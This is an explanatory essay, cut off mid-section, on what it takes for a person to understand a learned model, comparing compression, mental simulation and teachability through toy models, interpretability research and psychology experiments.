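# What it takes for a person to understand a learned model: compression, simulation and teachability

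## What there is to understand in a learned model

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. Neural networks are the best-known kind. They recognise faces, translate, play Go and write computer code, and scientists use them to make predictions and look for proofs. The engineers who build one can read every number inside it, but they usually cannot explain how it gets from a question to an answer. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what it would take for a person to understand such a system, and whether anyone can understand the largest ones. They disagree partly about the models and partly about what "understand" means.

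### From a short program to billions of numbers

Suppose researchers want a network that names the animal in a picture. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual steps in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The researchers collect pictures and label each one with the right name. They choose an architecture, which fixes how many artificial neurons the network has and which of them feed into which. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The architecture doesn't set the values of the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters (many writers call them all weights). Each setting of the parameters gives a different function from pictures to names.

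Training searches for a good setting. The weights start at random values, so at first the network's answers are useless. A loss function measures how far an answer lies from the label. Where labels are numbers, a common choice is the squared loss, (y − f_w(x))², in which x is the input, y the label and f_w(x) the output of the network with weights w. The average over all the training examples is a single number, L(w), and the training program shifts every weight a little in whichever direction makes that number smaller:

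w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) gives the slope of L with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The program repeats the step many times. Researchers then test the network on pictures it wasn't trained on, and if it does well, they use it. A language model is trained in much the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the label. A Go program can train on games it plays against itself.

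The code that defines and trains a model can be very short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, write that a network that learns to recognise objects takes under 100 lines of code but has millions of weights after training. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* has all that is needed to train and run a small GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python, and he describes everything else as "just efficiency".

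In practice, a good deal of the material behind a model is there for efficiency. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the Institute of Foundation Models' release of six language models, which included 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Engineers can read the code and change it on purpose, but nobody chose the largest model's 379 billion parameters one by one. They came out of a process that began with 15.1 trillion tokens of text.

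### Why access to every parameter is not enough

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In July, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that the company had published the weights. Anyone with enough disk space can now look up any parameter, but reading them all at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

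A model's length is only part of what makes it hard to understand. The network that Karpathy's script trains on a list of first names has 4,192 parameters. A person could read them all in seventy minutes and still not know why the network gives one next letter a higher probability than another.

The reader lacks a description that connects the arithmetic to the task. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, illustrate this by comparing neural networks with an older program. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their program ran for over a month and checked 1,834 cases. No human can check the proof step by step. Yet Appel and Haken could have said, at any moment, which case the program was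 on and what it was doing there, because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster. If a network were trained to sort graphs into those that four colours can cover and those that they cannot, an observer might be able to tell which graph it was processing, but would not understand how it was classifying that graph, even with every weight on the screen.

### Four objects of understanding

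People who argue about "understanding the model" often mean different things by it. They might want to understand the training procedure, the trained model as a whole, one particular output, or the part of the world that the model is about. Understanding one of these does not mean understanding the others.

The rule used to train a network can be transparent even if the learning it produces is opaque. Duede and Davey call the training procedure transparent, and point out that students in a first machine-learning course often write the main algorithm themselves. Stein and Raidl call learning opaque, even to designers with full access to it, but they are describing what happens when a computer applies the rule over and over. How the weights change can depend heavily on their starting values and on the particular training data, and each step starts from weights that earlier steps produced. Networks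 also do things in training that nobody predicted from the rule. In grokking, for example, a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity will never go away, because a learning process without those properties would be a different kind of learning. Even if they are right, someone might still understand the finished model without being able to retrace its training.

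Understanding the trained model as a whole means knowing how it turns inputs into outputs in general, including inputs that nobody has tried yet. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) emphasises these untried inputs, and says that people want an explanation of how a network generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new cases. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for such explanations in a network's internal parts and in what each part computes. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the field's results for language models are so far partial, and cover processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make those models interesting.

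Someone whose loan application a model has rejected has a narrower interest in why the model produced that particular output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "explainability" for this and "interpretability" for how a model operates in general, though many other writers use the two words interchangeably. An account of one output can help a person contest that output or decide how far to trust it, but it may be a poor guide to the next one. For example, a method that marks which pixels mattered in one photograph can mark quite different ones in a photograph that looks almost the same.

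The remaining object of understanding lies outside the model. A doctor may want to understand a disease, and care about a network that predicts it only as a means of studying the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses the philosopher John Greco's terms for this distinction. A street map of Manhattan is a vehicle of understanding, and the streets are its object. One can also study the map itself, including its colours and fonts, but people usually want a map in order to understand the streets.

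In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model can help people understand a phenomenon even if they know little about how the model works. Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After some rounds, the board is segregated. Understanding the simulation doesn't explain why real cities are segregated without evidence that people also move because too many of their neighbours are different from them. Sullivan calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty", and she holds that this, rather than a model's complexity or opacity, is mainly what prevents scientists from understanding the phenomenon. She extends the argument to "deep patient", a neural network that predicts illnesses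 from medical records more accurately than its competitors.

This distinction is helpful, but it seems easier to draw for checkerboards than for neural networks. Schelling knew his rule and could ask whether people follow it. Researchers may not know which features of the data a network's predictions depend on, which makes it hard to say what they should check in the world. For example, a model that sorts hospital patients by risk can score well overall but be badly wrong about one group because its predictions rest on an accidental pattern in the records. Finding this error requires learning about both the model and the patients. The debate is not settled, and *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) is a recent contribution to it.

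Neuroscience has a sharper form of the same problem because researchers there use neural networks as models of the brain's visual system. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues distinguish the complaint that nobody understands the network from the complaint that nobody understands how its activity corresponds to activity in the brain. Progress on one could leave the other unresolved. Scientists also don't always need a faithful picture of the network. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes that a simpler substitute for an opaque model can give scientists real understanding of a phenomenon even if it reproduces the original imperfectly, provided that they then investigate the substitute.

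### Knowledge, trust and the feeling of understanding

A person can know that an output is correct without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Bradford Skow. Someone can know that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it was put in acid, but have no idea what acid does to the paper, and so not understand why it turned red. If knowing the cause can fall short of understanding, so can knowing only that an answer is right. Duede and Davey describe how this could happen in mathematics. An opaque network produces a proof too long for any human to check, a separate, transparent program checks it, and mathematicians then know that the theorem is true. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that in the sciences, a network's output can direct researchers to a promising hypothesis, which they can then justify by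 other means, so the network's opacity doesn't weaken the justification.

Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds to knowledge. Some say it brings new abilities. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. Kareem Khalifa thinks this view is overstated. He takes understanding to be knowledge of a correct explanation, with no special mental ability beyond that. Both views require more than knowing that something is correct.

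People can trust a model because of its record, without understanding anything about it. Duede and Davey use the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she has been right often enough, her record alone makes it reasonable to believe her next theorem. Conversely, an engineer can understand a model well enough to see that no one should rely on it.

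The feeling of understanding is the least dependable sign of understanding. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that a bad explanation can satisfy a questioner. Psychologists have since found some support for this. Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. He and Dennis Dieks instead judge understanding by whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Users' reports that an explanation of a model "made sense" are therefore weak evidence that they understand the model.

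Understanding also comes in degrees and varies with the audience. Colaço and colleagues observe that people who train networks for a living will find the networks' workings less mysterious than outsiders do, and that an idea one generation finds unintelligible can become fundamental to the next generation's science.

### Three marks and four small models

If a feeling of understanding isn't enough to show that a person understands a model, we need other evidence, preferably evidence that another person can check. The three main candidates are compression, simulation and teachability. Compression means the person has a description of the model that is much shorter than the full list of its parameters. Simulation means the person can run such a description in their head and arrive at the model's output. Teachability means the person can learn from the model, or teach others what the model has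 learned, so that the learner does better on new cases.

These marks are easier to compare on models small enough to write out in full. Suppose a form has eight yes/no questions, and a model turns the answers into one yes/no verdict. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the form. Suppose also that training produced each of the four models below, and that someone has already worked out exactly what each one computes.

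- Model A gives the verdict yes if answers 2 and 5 are both yes, and no otherwise. The other six answers make no difference.
- Model B gives the verdict yes if the number of yes answers is odd, and no if it is even.
- Model C is a table with 256 entries, one verdict for each way of filling in the form. The entries are arbitrary, as if somebody had tossed a coin for every line.
- Model D writes the answers as a row of ones and zeros and applies a short scrambling rule to the row. It applies the same rule to the result, and so on, 1,000 times in all. One fixed bit of the final row is the verdict.

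## Compression: when a short description gives understanding

A person can state model A in one sentence but needs a table of 256 verdicts to state model C. This difference may explain why people can understand A and not C. Testing that explanation requires a way to measure the length of a description and evidence about whether people with shorter descriptions understand more.

### Measuring the length of a description

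The description length of a model is the number of bits (ones and zeros) it takes to state the model in an agreed language. A table of 256 yes/no verdicts takes 256 bits. If the verdicts follow a pattern, a shorter description may be enough. The shortest possible length is the table's Kolmogorov complexity, K(s), where s is the table written as a string of bits and K(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints s. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints it.

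K(s) depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another if the programmer adds an interpreter, so the shortest programs in two languages differ in length by at most a constant:

|K₁(s) − K₂(s)| ≤ c

The constant c is roughly the length of the interpreter and is the same for every string. It hardly matters for a string of a trillion bits, but it can matter more than anything else for a form with eight questions.

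A small language might start every description with four bits that name a kind of rule. One kind is "yes if all the marked answers are yes" and another is "yes if an odd number of the marked answers are yes". Each of these needs eight more bits to mark which questions count. A lookup rule needs 256 more bits. A repeated scrambling rule needs perhaps 40 more bits for the rule itself, 10 for the number of rounds, and 3 for the position of the bit to read at the end.

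Now suppose the language has only "and", "or" and "not". Each mention of an answer takes at least four bits, three for the question and one for whether the answer should be yes or no. Model A needs two mentions. Model B needs many more, because a formula for "exactly one of these two answers is yes" has to mention each answer twice, as in "1 and not 2, or 2 and not 1". Doubling the number of questions quadruples the number of mentions, so eight questions take 64, which is the minimum for any formula of this kind.

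| Model | Language with four kinds of rule | Formulas with only "and", "or" and "not" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 bits | 8 bits, plus one "and" |
| B | 12 bits | at least 256 bits |
| C | 260 bits | almost certainly more than 240 bits |
| D | 57 bits | unknown, but probably about as many as C |

Model B is therefore as simple as model A in one language, and no shorter than a lookup table in the other.

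These are all exact descriptions, but people usually make do with a rule that has exceptions. The minimum description length principle (MDL) deals with this by adding two lengths together. In the version in Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. Suppose a table agrees with model A on all but three of the 256 forms. The rule takes 12 bits, each exception takes 8 bits to point out, and another 8 bits are enough to say how many exceptions there are. The total is 44 bits instead of 256. Someone who remembers only the rule has a lossy description, which is 12 bits long and right about 253 forms.

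L(H) is awkward to define for a neural network. The parameters are real numbers, so someone has to decide how many digits to keep, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice affects the score. The prequential code avoids describing the parameters. The sender transmits the labels one at a time and encodes each with the predictions of a model trained on the earlier ones, so a model that learns quickly gives a short code. This is a good way to compare learning methods, but it doesn't produce a readable description of the finished network.

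### Most tables have no short description, but trained models are not random tables

There are 2²⁵⁶ possible tables of 256 verdicts. There are fewer than 2²⁰¹ strings of 200 bits or less, and each can describe at most one table. So in any language, fewer than one table in 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) has an exact description of 200 bits or less. The same counting shows that, at any size, almost all tables have no description much shorter than themselves.

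Training doesn't pick a function at random from all the possible ones. If it did, there would be almost no hope of finding short descriptions of large models. A network that correctly names animals in pictures it has never seen must be using some regularity in the pictures, because nobody can do better than guess at the missing entries of a table filled in by coin tosses.

A network can also be described exactly by its training program, training data and random starting values, because together these determine the finished weights, provided that the computer does the arithmetic in a fixed order. A Go network that learns only from games against itself uses no outside data, so its description is just the code, the rules of Go and a number to seed the random choices. This could be thousands of times shorter than the weights. For a language model, the description may not be shorter, because the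 training text can take up more room than the weights, as it does for the largest K2-Horizon model.

Nobody knows how short the shortest description of a given network is. No program can compute K(s) for every s. There is also a limit L, which depends on the axioms used, such that nobody can prove that a particular string has a complexity above L. Researchers can show that a short description exists by finding one, but failing to find one is little evidence that none exists.

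### Wilkenfeld's account

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, makes the strongest claim for short descriptions, which is that having a suitable one is what understanding consists in. He starts with his own logic students. Just before an exam, a student who has crammed might be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. Wilkenfeld still understands logic better than the student does, because he can rebuild the proof from a few facts and rules. His argument goes roughly like this:

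1. Understanding is a state of a person's mind. It comes in degrees, and the context settles which information about the subject is relevant.
2. Memorising is not enough. A graduate student Wilkenfeld knew once learned a whole proof by heart for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single line.
3. An experienced logician differs from that student in being able to reconstruct the proof from something simpler.
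4. People who understand a subject can deal with new cases, so it matters how much they can produce compared with how much they have to store.
5. Therefore one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more of the relevant information from a shorter accurate description.

The argument depends most on the step from 4 to 5. Someone could accept that experts produce a lot from a little and still think that this is a result of their understanding. Wilkenfeld replies that once we grant that the ratio matters, only details remain. That seems too quick, since the ratio could matter merely as a symptom of understanding.

 

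A fever can be a reliable sign of an infection without being the infection.

His second argument bears directly on large models. If someone understands a vastly complicated thing, her understanding has to fit in her head, so it must be simpler than the thing itself. This is hard to dispute, and it rules out understanding a trillion-parameter model by holding all the parameters in mind. But it implies only that understanding uses something simpler than its object, and many simpler things are useless for understanding that object.

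Wilkenfeld also considers cases where there seems to be nothing to compress. In one, he tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late from work because a meeting ran long. He allows that she has some understanding of why he is late, but says his wife understands it better because she has sat through such meetings and can work out more from the same fact.

*Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) also links understanding to compression, but it models what a person understands as a graph, a set of points with lines between them, where the lines might stand for causes or logical connections. The graph in the person's head is smaller than the structure it represents, and the person can then compress that graph further. For example, a graph with points a, b, c and d and lines ab, bc, ac and cd can be described as "every point connects to every other, except a to d and b to d". This is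 the two-part score again, with the summary as the hypothesis and the exceptions as corrections. It saves little with only four lines, but it can save a lot in a large graph.

Morales Carbonell also allows for summaries that permanently leave out uninteresting details, and he points out that a more compressed graph can be worse for a given task. A subway map, for example, is more compressed than a street map but less useful for finding your way on foot. If he is right, a description of a learned model has no single best length, because an engineer repairing the model and a doctor deciding when to distrust it need different details.

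### Short descriptions that don't help

Model D is a hard case for the idea that a short description is enough for understanding. Its description is less than a quarter as long as model C's, and a person could memorise it in a few minutes. She would then know exactly how the model works. But she couldn't say which of the eight answers matter most, or what would happen to a particular form if one answer changed, without going through the 1,000 rounds. If she were given the table of verdicts instead of the description, she would probably think the verdicts were random.

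The Go network is a realistic version of model D. Its training program and seed are a short, exact description of it, but the engineers who wrote the program don't know why the network prefers one move to another just from having written it.

Wilkenfeld says that compression counts only if a person can unpack the description, because understanding belongs to people. He uses this to answer an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys about the Sheffer stroke, a single logical connective that can replace "and", "or", "not" and all the others. A logic built on it uses fewer connectives than the usual one, but students find it much harder to follow. Wilkenfeld thinks most of us could only memorise proofs in such a system, so having fewer connectives would not help us understand them.

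The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Understanding now depends on the description's length and also, in large part, on what people can unpack and how long it takes them.

Smaller networks raise the same difficulty. Engineers often prune a network, which means deleting the weights that matter least, or distil it, which means training a smaller network to copy its outputs. Either method might reduce a billion weights to a hundred million. The smaller network needs less computation to run, but like Karpathy's tiny network, it is still a list of numbers with no explanation attached.

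*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) splits the length of an explanation into a representation cost, for stating the parts of the model and how they connect, and an interpretation cost, for relating those parts to concepts a person already has. Rewriting a model in fewer bits improves the explanation only if the saving is at least as large as any rise in the interpretation cost. That cost might rise, for example, if the rewrite replaces parts that match human concepts with fewer parts that don't. The interpretation cost also varies from person to person, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure people tend to find readable, but how well this works depends on guessing correctly what those kinds are.

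### Subjects that people know as catalogues

Short descriptions may not be necessary for understanding, either. No short theory generates the bones, muscles and nerves of the human body, and medical students learn them largely by heart, but we would still say that an experienced anatomist understands anatomy.

The anatomist's knowledge contains a good deal of compression. The left side of the body mostly mirrors the right, neighbouring vertebrae resemble one another, and the shape of a joint limits how it can move. Similarly, an English speaker knows the rule "add -ed" for the past tense, a long list of exceptions, and small patterns among the exceptions, such as sing/sang and ring/rang. Both cases fit L(H) + L(D|H) well, with an unusually long second term.

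Catalogues with no pattern, such as a telephone directory or model C, are at the far end. Someone who memorised model C's table could predict every verdict and say what would happen if any answer changed. Wilkenfeld would call this memory without understanding. He knows the multiplication tables up to 12 by heart, but says he understands them because he can also rebuild them by repeated addition. Model C has no such rule for rebuilding its table. One could reply that a person who knows the table, and knows that coin tosses produced it, isn't missing anything. Both views are defensible, and the disagreement is mostly about what "understanding" means.

 

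Catalogue subjects such as anatomy show that understanding doesn't require one compact description of the whole. Anatomists rely on hundreds of local regularities and memorize the rest. Large learned models may turn out to be more like anatomy than like Newton's laws.

### Do people find compressible concepts easier to learn?

These arguments rely on intuitions about cases. The psychologist Jacob Feldman tested a related claim by experiment in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). His concepts, like models A to C, were rules over yes/no features, but they used three or four features instead of eight. He measured a concept's complexity by the number of literals (mentions of a feature) in the shortest equivalent formula using "and", "or" and "not".

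Feldman built on a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Three binary features give eight possible objects, and concepts that include four of them fall into six logical types. Shepard and his colleagues had found that type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and then type VI. Listing the four members of any such concept takes 12 literals. Feldman compressed these lists and got lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for types I to VI, which matches the order of difficulty.

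Feldman then extended the test to 41 types of concept in six families, with 215 people who each saw only one family. The objects were drawings of amoebas, whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. A screen showed all the amoebas at once, with members of a "species" in the upper half and non-members in the lower half. After 10 to 20 seconds the display disappeared, and the person classified every amoeba, one at a time, in random order. Feldman tested most concepts in two versions, one with the smaller group labelled as the species and one with the larger.

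People made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas, and they did better when the smaller group was the species. These two factors together explained about half of the variation in performance (R² = 0.50). Within single families, formula length explained 37 to 98 per cent of it, but some families contain only three or four types, so a close fit there is weak evidence. Feldman wrote that much variation remained unexplained, especially for concepts with four features.

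Some of Feldman's complexity values are also too high, because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general and he used approximate methods. His formula for type III has six literals, but "(not a and not c) or (c and not b)" picks out the same four objects with four. Type IV needs only five. With the corrected values, types II and III have the same complexity, although people find type II easier. The values therefore no longer match the 1961 results exactly, though the broad trend remains.

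The choice of language matters here as well. Type VI is model B with three questions and with odd and even swapped. In a language that has "an odd number of", it would take three literals and should be easier than type III, yet people found it the hardest of the six. So people who learn from examples behave as if their language had only "and", "or" and "not". But anyone who hears the rule for model B in words can use it at once. Feldman's experiments measure how hard it is to find a pattern in a few seconds, not how hard it is to understand one that someone else has found.

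In a commentary published with the paper, *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important within a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) addressed part of that question using both regular and highly irregular categories defined by two dimensions. They reported that description length gave a good account of how well people learned the categories. The main rival theories hold that people store individual examples and compare new cases with them, without summarising anything. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* presents the effect of complexity as evidence that people don't rely on storage alone. These experiments support a link between compressibility and ease of learning for small, artificial concepts, but they don't test whether people who have learned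 a concept understand it.

### Scoring explanations of neural networks

Interpretability researchers now use description length to choose between explanations of a network. Much of this work concerns sparse autoencoders. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

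Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a code for sending activations to a friend. If L₀ features out of D are active, and each needs B bits to say how strongly, the length is at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D)

One layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 activations per token, which take 5,376 bits at seven bits each. An autoencoder that describes them with 65 features from a dictionary of 25,000 needs about 1,405 bits, because each feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and seven bits for its value. This shorter description captures 93 per cent of the variance in the activations.

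The figure of 1,405 bits leaves out the dictionary, which contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at the same precision. After about 34,000 tokens, the bits saved by the shorter messages exceed the size of the dictionary. A person who wants to read the messages has a harder job, because she has to learn what the 25,000 features mean.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also used description length to pick the size of the dictionary. They trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries gave dots and fragments, and very large ones gave features that looked like whole digits from the training set. The shortest total description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes. This is a nice result, since people would also describe digits by their strokes, but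 it comes from one simple dataset. Besides a short description, they require that a person be able to understand each feature separately and add the explanations together, because features can interact in far too many ways for anyone to hold in working memory.

Shortening a written explanation can make it less accurate. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), language models wrote explanations of features, and the researchers scored each explanation partly by how well another model could use it to predict the feature's activity. Limiting explanations to ten words lowered these scores for features from a model with 8 billion parameters, but made little difference for features from a model with 160 million.

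Other researchers apply description length to a network's parameters. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, observe that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their method splits the parameters into components that add up to the original network, using as few components as possible on any one input and keeping each one as simple as possible. It recovered the parts of toy networks whose workings they already knew, with small errors. Later that year, members of the same group used the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) to recover the parts of a toy network on which the earlier method had failed. They also found that the earlier analysis of another toy network had been wrong, which shows that a short description can be convincing but incorrect.

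Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but real language model (67 million parameters). They found 9,972 active components, of which the model needs about 205 for any one token. When they kept only the components that mattered for each token, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached about 12 per cent of the way through training. They also searched for the combinations of supposedly unneeded components whose removal would do the most damage. A short search changed the predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a search 16 times as long changed them drastically (40.2). So some of what the short description leaves out does affect the output, at least under deliberately hostile tests.

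Such tests are needed because a description can be short on every input and still be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for each training example, built only to reproduce the network's output on that example. Each input would then need just one component, and the output would match perfectly. But the collection would be a lookup table, like model C, and would not explain how the network handles new inputs. Requiring that unneeded components be removable in any combination rules out this trick.

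A more basic problem is that Bushnaq and colleagues count the parameters the network uses on an input, but they want a short account of the computation those parameters carry out. They describe the count as a stand-in for that account, and say they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

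## Simulation: running a model in the head and predicting what it will do

Model D's description is short enough to memorise, but a person can't run it fast enough for it to be useful. Some computer scientists therefore treat running the model as the test of understanding it. This idea is easier to check than Wilkenfeld's, because researchers can show people an input, ask what the model will do with it, and count the right answers.

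### What simulating a model involves

The usual definition of simulatability comes from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person who has an input and the model's parameters can step through every calculation that leads to the output, in "reasonable" time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses nearly the same definition.

Lipton concludes that linear models, decision trees and lists of rules are not interpretable in themselves, and that a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. At the time, people often said that linear models were interpretable and neural networks weren't. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Most people can do this for three inputs, but nobody will do it for 10,000. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer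 determines the next question. A small tree is easy to follow, but a very deep one isn't.

A tree can also be easy to run but hard to understand as a whole. If every path has 20 questions, the tree can have over a million endpoints, but running it on a single input means answering only 20 questions. A person could do that in a minute or two without seeing most of the tree. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation behind a single output.

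"Reasonable" time is vague, but Lipton thinks the vagueness covers only several orders of magnitude because human capacity is limited. That seems right. People could argue about where to draw the line between one minute and 17 hours, a factor of about a thousand, but simulating the largest networks would take far longer.

The definition leaves some other choices open. A person might do the calculations in her head or on paper, and she can simulate many more models on paper. She might predict the exact output or an approximate one, such as a price to the nearest $100,000. She might predict the output for a given input, which is called forward simulation. Or she might predict how the output would change if the input changed, which is called counterfactual simulation and is what a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know.

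### Steps and memory in the four small models

The four models of the eight-question form differ greatly in how many steps and how much memory a person needs to run them. In the table below, a step is reading one answer or working out one new bit. The memory column doesn't count the model's description, which the person also has to remember or keep in front of her.

| Model | Description | Steps for one form | Memory while running | Effect of changing one answer |
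|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 bits | at most 2 | 1 bit | flips the verdict only if it is answer 2 or 5 and the other of these is yes |
| B | 12 bits | 8 | 1 bit | always flips the verdict |
| C | 260 bits | 8 | up to 8 bits | unknown without looking up another line |
| D | 57 bits | 8,000 | about 26 bits | unknown without starting again |

For model A, she reads answer 2, stops if it is no, and otherwise reads answer 5. For model B, she goes through the eight answers and switches between "even" and "odd" at every yes. For model C, each answer rules out half of the remaining lines in the table, so eight answers leave one line. For model D, she has to work out eight new bits in each of 1,000 rounds while keeping track of the old row, the new row and the round number.

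Models B and C take the same number of steps, although C's description is more than 20 times as long. Model D's description is much shorter than C's, but D takes 1,000 times as many steps. So the length of a model's description is not a reliable guide to how easy the model is to run.

At one bit per second, the person would need over two hours to run model D in her head. If she got each bit right 99.9 per cent of the time, her chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 1 in 3,000. Paper would help a good deal, both by preventing slips and by letting her skip rounds. Eight bits can form only 256 different rows, so some row must come up again within 256 rounds, and from then on the rows repeat in a loop. With a written list of the rows, which she wouldn't have when working in her head, she could spot the repeat, work out where in the loop round 1,000 falls and skip the rest.

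Psychologists usually put the capacity of working memory at about four items, a figure that *Ensemble perception during multiple-object tracking* also uses. An item can hold more than one bit. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember as nine letters but easy as CIA, FBI and NSA, and someone used to binary could treat a row of model D as a single number from 0 to 255. Simulating model D therefore places a heavy but perhaps not impossible demand on memory, and the number of steps is a bigger obstacle.

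The arithmetic needed to run a model by hand grows quickly in neural networks. Karpathy's tiny network, which generates made-up names, multiplies by most of its 4,192 parameters once per letter. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person with a pencil would need about ten hours to produce one letter.

### How much people can run in their heads

Much of what psychologists know about mental simulation comes from studies of simple machines. In *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, Mary Hegarty describes experiments in which people looked at a drawing of a pulley system and said which way a particular pulley would turn when someone pulled the rope. They took longer the further the pulley was from the pulled end of the rope. If they had imagined all the parts moving at once, as happens in a real pulley system, they should have taken about equally long for any pulley. They looked at the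 pulley in question and the parts before it in the chain, but not at the parts after it. Hegarty concludes that people simulate a machine piecemeal, working out one part and then using the result to work out the next.

People simulating a machine in their heads have to store intermediate results, and they run out of memory. In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty reports that people with weaker spatial ability make most of their errors on parts late in the chain of motion. She also wrote a computer program that imitates a person reasoning about two pulleys, a weight and five stretches of rope. With unlimited memory, the program worked out every movement in 12 cycles. With room for three items, it stopped at cycle 8, before it reached the second pulley. It finished with room for four. It also finished with room for three if it discarded results as soon as it no longer needed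 them, so managing memory well can apparently make up for having less of it.

Writing things down helps too. In one experiment, Hegarty and a colleague let some people make notes on the drawing, such as arrows for the direction of each pulley. Only about half did. Among people with weaker spatial ability, the note-takers made fewer errors, but they chose to take notes, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

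People seem to have a very limited ability to imagine several movements at once. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, report nine experiments with 313 people. Participants watched an animation of a bouncing ball, which then vanished, and judged when it would have reached the ground. They did this well with one ball but much worse with two. A model in which a person moves one imagined ball at a time fitted their two-ball answers better than a model in which both balls move together.

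The psychologists tested several other explanations. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) describes follow-ups in which offering people money for correct answers made no difference and having the two balls move in tandem helped slightly. People did far better when both balls stayed visible. Ullman had expected the imagination to manage three or four objects, and said that "people feel like they should be able to move more than one."

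These results suggest that a neural network would be hard to simulate in the head. The neurons in one layer all act on the same input, and the next layer combines their outputs, so a person would have to take the neurons one at a time and remember every output until the layer was complete. But a bouncing ball is not much like a calculation in a network, and the results don't give an exact limit for learned models.

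People can sometimes skip the steps altogether. Schwartz and Black gave people a row of interlocking gears and asked which way the last one would turn. At first, people imagined each gear turning. After a while, they noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and used that rule instead. *Context congruence* describes a version with seven gears and another rule, which is to count the gears and, if the number is odd, predict that the last one turns the same way as the first. This is model B's rule applied to gears, and it works as well for 700 gears as for seven.

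The limits found by Hegarty and by Balaban and Ullman therefore apply to running a mechanism part by part. If somebody finds a better description of the mechanism, it can remove most of the parts a person has to run.

### People overrate what they could explain

Ullman's remark fits Frank Keil's finding that people overrate their grasp of everyday devices, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe Leonid Rozenblit and Keil's original procedure. People first rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

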